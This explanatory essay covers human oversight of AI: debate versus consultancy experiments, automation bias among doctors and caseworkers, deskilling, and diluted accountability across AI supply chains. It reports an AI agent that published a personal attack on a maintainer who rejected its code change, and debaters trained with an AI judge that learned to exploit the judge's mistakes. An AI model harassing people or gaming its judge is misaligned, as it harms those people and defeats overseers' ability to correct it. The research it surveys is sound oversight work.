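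RLHF lets people give bad outputs low ratings, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this safeguard works only if people's preferences are a good measure of how well they have overseen the system. They would allow preference-based training as part of oversight if developers check approvals against an independent measure. In the example, someone would decide a sample of approved claims again from scratch and train the model on those results. B would lose its advantage on that sample because it is right less often than A.

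Developers increasingly use AI systems instead of people to rate answers. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. Using AI raters might also weaken the loop, since a tired person's approval would count for less. But the AI raters may have learned their preferences from people, as reward models do.

### A second AI to argue the other side

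If one persuasive AI misleads people, a second one could point out its mistakes. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. In the welfare office, one system would defend the refusal while the other looked for reasons to grant the claim. The second system would have a strong incentive to find the landlord's letter about separate rooms and could point the caseworker to it.

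Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser is told to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. A judge who always agrees with the adviser therefore scores 50%, however intelligent the adviser is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

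*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text and the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had a more surprising result with the same kind of set-up: debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Persuasive skill was useful when the side with the right answer also had it, although it had harmed judges when only one side did.

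This advantage partly depended on the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer. A caseworker can open the whole file, so if she has time to read it, debate may help her less than it helped Khan and colleagues' judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to assess claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser that was sometimes wrong. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell further after consultancy, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

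Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debater and adviser. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50% (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people who gave up a wrong belief and then guessed. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, about a hundred each, and chance alone could produce the nine-point gap between the two final scores in groups of that size.

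The researchers also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, was more promising and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. An office using this method would have to pay several caseworkers to read both sides of each case.

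Even with debate, people were still wrong in about four out of ten of the harder cases. Debate also gives hurried reviewers two sets of arguments to read, so it is most likely to help when one side can show them something the other has left out.

Replacing the human judge with an AI system would save time, but the results are less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

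Developers can also use debate during training, rewarding a model for winning against an opponent that tries to expose its errors. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained this way exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI as the judge, and accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

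## Do trained professionals catch the errors?

Many participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online. Doctors, judges and experienced caseworkers know their subject and may have made the same kind of decision for years without a machine, so employers and lawmakers expect them to catch more errors. Researchers have tested that expectation mostly in medicine, where they can take cases with a known diagnosis and plant errors in the advice.

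### Doctors with a mistaken adviser

The problem is older than language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes 2004 work by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Regulators later called for explanations to protect against such errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations.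 A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to discard the prediction. The explanations may have undone more than half of the damage or slightly added to it, since the confidence interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points.

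In other studies, the benefit to doctors depended on the kind of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas behind the prediction raised it only to 88.5%, and this further gain may be due to chance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step explanation scored about 12 points higher than those with no advice, a statistically significant gain. The gains from seeing the model's standard answer (5.0 points) or a list of possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were smaller and may be due to chance.

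A chatbot also differs from an image model in that the doctor can decide whether to consult it. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual sources. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

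NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, from graders who did not know which group each doctor was in. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

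The course did not make the doctors immune to flawed AI advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so doctors given the flawed advice may or may not have done worse than they would have alone.

Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The researchers made up suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

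| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so an employer who watched them only in normal operation would not have seen the benefit of experience.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell markedly among early trainees but stayed stable among advanced ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists,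 and that biased answers greatly reduced the gain. Less experienced doctors therefore seem to benefit most from good advice and to be most easily misled by bad advice.

### A system that gets worse

Planted errors test whether a doctor can reject individual wrong answers. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors also notice that the system itself has broken down. They called their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in specialist training, and 11 were experienced doctors.

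Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw pictures of the sound waves and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In those last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

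Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants who answered wrongly there had accepted its recommendation. They did so 42% of the time.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. In the last block, they scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to protect participants from following bad advice. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate over the experiment, but every time they changed an answer to match the AI's in the last block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

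That 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. So the experiment is decent evidence that judging first did not help much here, and weak evidence that it does harm. Experiments on other tasks have tested the same safeguard.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so.

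The judge-first group had especially good evidence of the decline, because they committed to an answer each time and would have seen their disagreements with the AI increase. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she will disagree with it on 26% of recordings (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If it is always wrong, she will disagree with it on 80%.

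Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led many participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. Few real systems decline from 90% to 0% within forty cases. Professional experience made no difference to the results, unlike in the mammogram studies, but only 11 participants had much of it.

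### When are two better than one?

In the heart-sound trial, participants working with the AI never did as well as the better of the AI alone and people alone. In the first block they scored 81%, while the AI alone scored 90%. In the later blocks they beat the AI but scored lower than people did without it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that this is common. Its meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that this shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and concentrated in decision-making tasks. It also reports that people with AI did better than people working alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

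Both results can occur in the same workplace. Caseworkers may make better decisions with the software than without it, yet still make more mistakes than the software would make alone.

It is hard for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two. Take again a doctor who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes and yes-or-no answers. They disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the doctor is right in 8 of those and the AI in 18. If she always keeps her own answer, she scores 80%, and if she always accepts the AI's, she scores 90%. To score more than 90%, she has to overrule the AI selectively and be right in more than half of the cases where she does.

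If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they disagree on 44 cases and the doctor is right in 32 of them, so she should normally insist. How much she should defer depends on the AI's current accuracy, which she may not know. A doctor who believed the advertised 96% would expect to be right in only about 3 of 22 disagreements, so participants in the heart-sound trial had good reason to defer at the start. Their mistake was failing to revise this judgment as the disagreements accumulated.

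*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes medicine safer only if it does not fail on the same cases as the first, for the same reasons. If the mistakes of the doctor and the 90% AI are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, and a referee who always chose the right answer when either had it could reach 98%. If the AI is wrong only where the doctor is wrong too, the same referee could reach only 90%, and the doctor's review adds nothing. To know what review could achieve, a hospital should measure how often each is wrong and where their mistakes overlap.

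Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning, although GPT-4 did well when it worked on the cases alone, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts. A later trial with a different kind of task found a modest improvement.

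### Screeners who overrode the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally gave wrong advice to officials who were making decisions about real children, and the county was open about it. No ethics board would let researchers do this deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the records to see how the officials had reacted.

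The county's hotline workers take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to send someone to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool showed some families' scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores, and most differed only slightly from those shown.

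Workers needed extra approval to override the tool when it labelled an investigation mandatory. They still overrode 34% of all these labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they were only modestly more likely to override wrong labels than labels overall.

They did much better when the tool understated the danger. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. The visits that followed supported their decisions, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

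Overstated scores showed no such clear pattern, except at the very top of the scale. One possible reason is that hotline workers fear missing a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges that found the opposite tendency. When sentencing recommendations for violent offences contained errors, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient and discount those that were too harsh.

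These workers did not follow the tool blindly, but they may not have known that its scores were wrong. If a caller describes a small child who has been alone since yesterday, a worker will order a visit whatever the score is. The county expected the score to be only one of several factors in deciding whether to investigate. A reviewer who decides on her own evidence can thus stop errors without recognizing them, but then she has nothing to report to the people who could repair the system. Similarly, participants in the heart-sound trial overrode most of the wrong answers in the last block, but few said that the system had deteriorated.

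The "right" score in this study is only the one the model would have produced with correct inputs, and it may still have been a poor prediction for a given family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. The workers had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, where the data were correct. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool also gave a score without reasons, so the workers had no summary to discourage them from opening the records, though displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because all the workers had the same set-up.

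Caseworkers who defer to software only some of the time can also treat groups unequally. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) distinguish automation bias in public decisions from *selective adherence*, in which a decision maker follows an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. Suppose the welfare software wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 claims from citizens and 10 of every 100 from immigrants. If caseworkers overturn eight of the wrong refusals for citizens but only four for immigrants, immigrants end up with three times as many wrongful refusals, even though the software treated both groups alike. Caseworkers would have caught 60% of the errors overall, a figure that might look respectable but would not show the disparity.

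A study by Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in jailing widened after Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse.

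*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the United States Military Academy were also less prone to automation bias than the general public. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, but people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways, and the comparison can't separate those differences from the effects of training. The paper also warns that overcoming automation bias does not automatically correct the opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, in which people disregard useful advice because they have seen the system make mistakes.

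### What long use does to skill

The Allegheny workers could judge a call without the tool because their job had once required it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the tool arrives will do as well. These newcomers may never acquire the skill, and experienced workers may lose it without practice, which researchers call *deskilling*.

Bainbridge described the first process among plant operators in 1983. It is plausible for doctors too, but there is still little direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied the risk in an observational study at several centres, looking at endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, after exposure to AI. Such a study can show that performance without AI has worsened, but it cannot establish that AI was the cause, because the mix of patients, the workload or the staff may have changed in the same period. A stronger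 test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months, then have everyone work without it, and test them again later to see whether any lost skill returns.

The heart-sound trial was far too short to show deskilling. People's unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in it fell. If the same thing happens over months of daily work, a doctor may stop consulting her own judgement well before it gets worse, and then lose the practice that keeps it good.

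An office may not notice that its caseworkers are getting worse at catching errors while its software is improving. Suppose the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims and caseworkers catch 80% of them, so 10 get through. Five years later, a better version makes 25 mistakes, but the caseworkers are out of practice and catch only 60%. Ten still get through, so the office's final error rate is unchanged. If a faulty update then causes 200 mistakes, 80 get through, compared with 40 if the caseworkers had still been catching 80%.

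In a trial by Schlicker and colleagues, having doctors judge first did not improve their decisions, but the researchers point out that it may still help preserve the doctors' skill. However, it takes longer.

### Laboratory and workplace

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the advice was wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi and colleagues' treatment group, half of the heart sounds, and 12 of the 40 later mammograms. Researchers include this many errors so they can measure how often people miss them. At work, a reviewer might see one error in twenty files or one in a hundred. She may be even more likely to miss each error because she has little reason to expect it, but she will see far fewer of them.

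Rare errors also make it almost impossible for one person to notice a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy. If that accuracy slips from 95% to 85%, the doctor who is right 80% of the time will disagree with the AI in about 29 of 100 cases instead of 23. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 4, so she can't reliably tell that the AI has become less accurate. A hospital with 10,000 cases could easily detect the change, since chance would move the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points, but it would have to record what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues likewise conclude that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

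Doctors on many wards have less time than the participants in these trials did. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. This extra information may help doctors catch errors, as access to the original records may have helped the hotline workers. Some participants may also take more care over a real patient than an invented one, who can't be harmed.

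Two field trials found less deference than laboratory studies suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. To check whether doctors just adopted PreA's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to tell clinical notes written with its help from those written without it. The classifier did little better than guessing, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This counts against wholesale copying, but it is little evidence of whether doctors catch errors, because a doctor who agrees with a correct chatbot writes the same note as one who reached the diagnosis alone.

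The other trial involved 205 general practices in the British health service and gave doctors an AI stethoscope. The National Herald's *AI-enabled stethoscopes may boost diagnosis of heart diseases* reports that doctors found markedly more heart disease in the patients they examined with it. But use declined over time in many practices, which blamed the extra steps and the poor connection to patient records, and the total number of heart failure diagnoses was similar with and without the device. Laboratory experiments on overreliance miss this kind of failure because participants can't stop using the device.

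Feedback may be the most important difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that most left out design features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback. Explanations were associated with better results than either partner achieved alone when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that feedback caused the improvement, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. The finding is plausible, because people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong.

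Professionals do not always find out whether their decisions were right. An endoscopist may get a laboratory report on tissue she removed, but not on a growth she missed. A caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may hear about it if the claimant appeals, but if the claimant gives up, the file looks like a correct decision. A hotline worker who wrongly declines to investigate learns of the mistake only if somebody calls again.

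## How does sharing the work of development dilute responsibility?

Suppose the welfare claimant appeals against the refusal, and the tribunal asks why the office counted her flatmate as her partner. The office replies that the software did so and that a company supplied it. The company replies that it only adapted a model that another firm had trained, using household records from a third firm. Both replies are true, but the tribunal still does not know why the software counted the flatmate as a partner.

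*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who in 2007 called whoever the actor has to answer to the *forum*. In the appeal, the tribunal is the forum and the office is the actor. The office doesn't know enough to explain the refusal, and the records firm, which could explain its part, doesn't have to answer to this tribunal.

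Auditors, regulators, professional bodies and the press can also act as forums, with different powers. A newspaper can embarrass the records firm but can't make it open its files, while a regulator with the right to demand documents can.

### Many hands and other barriers

The political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, which the online introduction *The Problem of Many Hands* lists among its sources. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Computers add to the difficulty because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, when people and machines share tasks, it can be hard to directly link the person who acts to the person who suffers the result.

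In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers in the context of machine learning.

The other three barriers are excuses that the welfare office or its suppliers might offer. With *bugs*, the company says all software contains errors, so nobody is at fault for this one. With the *computer as scapegoat*, the office says "the system refused you", as if the system were an official. With *ownership without liability*, the company keeps the rights to the software and the income from it but disclaims responsibility for what the software does. Many hands can block accountability even if nobody makes an excuse and everyone answers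 the tribunal honestly.

### From the data to the caseworker's desk

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) gives the example of a power plant whose surveillance system detects people at the perimeter. The system might begin as academic research, which volunteers turn into a free software library with a trained model. A contractor then trains that model further to work with the plant's cameras, and the plant's own staff may adapt it again.

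The welfare software could have a similar history. The records firm might have compiled its household data for advertisers and labelled any two adults at one address a "couple", which was accurate enough for advertising.

| Contributor | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Records firm | What "couple" means in its data | The labels |
| Model developer | How the general model performs on the developer's own tests | The model, for all customers at once |
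| Adapter, who trains the model to recognise couples | How often it agrees with the records firm's labels | The training examples |
| Integrator, who connects it to the office's files | Which documents reach it (forms, payslips and bank records, but no letters) | The inputs and the caseworker's screen |
| Welfare office | The law, the number of claims and the complaints | The rules for refusal, the time per file, and whether to use the software |
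| Caseworker | This claimant's file, including the landlord's letter about separate rooms | This decision |

The adapter tests the model on more records from the same firm, and the model scores well because the labels on those records contain the same mistake. The integrator leaves out letters because they come in every format and few of them matter. If either had done otherwise, the software might have got this claim right. So the fault lies partly in how their work fits together, and each could pass an inspection of their own part.

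*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about risks that others built into it. Suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how several suppliers' work interacts and appear only once the system is in use. All three could apply to the flatmate.

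The table also shows a mismatch between knowledge and power. The caseworker knows the most about the claimant but can correct only that person's decision, so the same error will affect the next pair of flatmates. The model developer could change the software's behaviour everywhere but has probably never heard of the joint-income rule.

A list of duties helps only in part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) describes responsibilities from defining the problem, through collecting, labelling and cleaning data, to training, fine-tuning, testing and deployment. With such a list, the welfare office would know whom to ask about each step. But the list would also need to assign someone to check whether a label made for advertisers suits a benefits rule, because that question doesn't belong to any single step.

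The chain may change too quickly for anyone to trace it. If the model developer releases an update in March, the office no longer uses the model that the adapter tested in January. According to a review of research on algorithmic supply chains on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, the actors and data flows keep changing, and a few large providers are becoming so important that holding them to account may be politically difficult.

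### Five checkers or one?

More contributors could also mean more chances to catch a mistake. Suppose a single checker catches 90% of a system's faults and leaves 10%. Five checkers who each catch a share c, and whose misses are unrelated, leave

(1 − c)⁵

That is more than 10% only if c is below about 37%, because 0.63⁵ is about 0.10. So five fairly careless checkers can match one very good one, as long as they are careless about different things.

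| Each of the five catches | Left out of 1,000 faults if their misses are unrelated | Left if they all miss the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | fewer than 1 | 100 |
| 50% | about 31 | 500 |
| 37% | about 99 | 630 |
| 30% | about 168 | 700 |

People may check less carefully when they know that others will check too. But if one person checking alone would catch 90% of faults, each of five checkers would have to catch fewer than 37% for this effect alone to make the group worse than that one person. Sharing the work can therefore make each person less careful and still make the system safer.

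Overlap is a more serious problem, because five people who all miss the same faults catch no more than one of them would. The records firm, the adapter and anyone else who tests the software against the "couple" labels will all approve the error about flatmates. Another test against those labels would not reveal it, but one person comparing 50 refusals with the landlords' letters could.

Faults that arise where two parts meet have a similar effect. Suppose each of the five specialists checks only for faults within the parts and catches 90% of them. Together they miss almost none of those faults, but they miss every fault between parts. If faults between parts make up more than about a tenth of the total, the five specialists miss more than a single generalist who catches 90% of all faults.

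### What engineers consider their job

When an AI system is built through a long supply chain, somebody has to feel responsible for how the parts fit together. Widder and Nafus asked 27 people who build AI systems how they saw their responsibility for possible harms. The participants worked at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Many did not see the questions in guidelines for responsible AI as theirs to answer, or did not think they had the ability or power to act on them.

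Their reasons depended on their place in the chain. When asked about worrying uses, a researcher who had developed a general method for making models more accurate could think only of the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another participant compared his position to that of someone who makes pipe-making equipment when a customer turns one of the pipes into a gun barrel.

An engineer in the middle of the development chain assembled a machine translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it belonged to an open-source project. He expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations, and he placed final responsibility with the client who would deploy the service.

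A technical lead nearer the users, who worked on virtual reality software for defence clients, worried about flaws that would make his company look bad. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, and he thought he shouldn't be involved in those conversations. People at the top of the development chain had said that responsibility lay further down, but the researchers found that this lead, who was further down, had left it to his colleagues.

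*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sums up the pattern as people taking responsibility only for the components they control directly. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already found that developers passed the main responsibility to the user, regardless of how much responsibility they showed themselves. Companies do this too. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder writes that OpenAI disavowed accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of the workers who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, because a subcontractor employed them. He compares this to how Nike once disavowed accountability for the factories that made its shoes.

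There is a good case for dividing the work this way. Nobody can keep a whole large system in mind, so programmers split it into *modules*, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. A person who improves a general training method can't foresee every use of it. Widder and Nafus accept this, and they criticise ethics checklists for assuming that each engineer can see and control the whole system. But they object to treating the relationship with suppliers and users as one more task to hand to somebody else.

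Some participants did look beyond their own module. A client asked one engineer's team for "object tracking". When she inspected the training videos, she saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only one to look at the data. A colleague who had read only the project's name would have had little reason to object.

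Concern for reputation had a similar effect. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that a customer was using its software unethically. Nearly half of the participants also mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that outside pressure can make engineers see a harm as their responsibility. But such pressure covers only some harms. One researcher who worked on military weapons was interested in mathematical bias in the systems and less concerned with whom his customers chose to target.

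The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers found participants partly through existing contacts. The interviews record what people believed about their jobs, so they don't show how many faults were missed as a result. They do make it plausible that checks along a supply chain miss the same things more than they repeat the same work, since each person looked mainly at their own part and assumed that someone else would consider how the system would be used.

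### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. They call this *constitutive* unaccountability, because the arrangement leaves nobody who could be the actor in Bovens's definition. Most writers on the subject instead treat many hands as an obstacle that clearer duties or better records could remove.

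The researchers began with 15 academic papers, then reanalysed 27 interviews from their earlier project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were lawyers or legal scholars, and seven worked on the social side of AI. The researchers sorted their findings into 20 conditions. Several are specific forms of the problem of many hands, such as duties spread within one organisation, duties spread between organisations, and AI agents that start further agents. Another is *nominal responsibility*, where a person is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to step in.

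One of the two conditions that appeared only in the interviews was that ethical guidelines and professional standards existed, but people who built or ran AI systems had never heard of them or had never put them into practice. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed fit this description. An office could do something about this problem fairly cheaply.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their list by turning each condition into a question and applying the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and accounts that made it look human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it.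 OpenClaw's licence disclaimed liability for all contributors. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in the OpenClaw case.

That number overstates how hopeless the case was. Two of the questions are whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or experience consequences. The answer to both would be no for any AI system the researchers might have examined, even one in an office where everyone's duties were clear. The researchers also chose OpenClaw because it is unusually autonomous, which they acknowledge may have raised the number.

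Nguyen and colleagues say that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement persists, but that changing it may. This strong claim depends on what counts as the arrangement. If the arrangement includes the rules about who must answer to whom, the claim is close to true by definition. The tribunal, for example, can't question the records firm until the rules let it. In the matplotlib case, a duty to register could have removed the main obstacle, which was that nobody knew who ran the agent.

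The researchers concede much of this. They place their conditions on a scale that starts with problems existing measures can solve, such as unclear duties within an organisation. Most of the rest would need new rules or different incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, because an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse. That matters if only the AI system could be held accountable, but in the welfare office a manager chose to use the software and a company chose to sell it.

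Their argument is stronger about the explanation a forum can get. The manager can explain why she bought the software, and the tribunal can decide that she was reckless to buy software whose errors she couldn't trace. But she still can't tell the claimant why it classified the flatmate as a partner, because nobody in the chain kept that knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues would call this relocating accountability instead of restoring it. A rule could make the manager answer for the refusal (who should bear the blame after a harm is a separate question), but it wouldn't enable her to explain the error.

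They also point out that some organisations benefit from the confusion, which talk of obstacles tends to miss. One interviewee compared AI developers to an aircraft maker that blames a supplier for a failed part. Another said that companies treat the uses of their AI as almost a trade secret. Such companies may have little interest in a clear list of who did what.

### When AI writes the code

Programmers now also share the work with AI agents, which can't be held accountable. Most of the evidence comes from *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they're added to the program.

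*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

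The doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI use had raised output by about 46%. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Human review fell behind as the number of pull requests grew. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later, and throughout, they approved about half without comment. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

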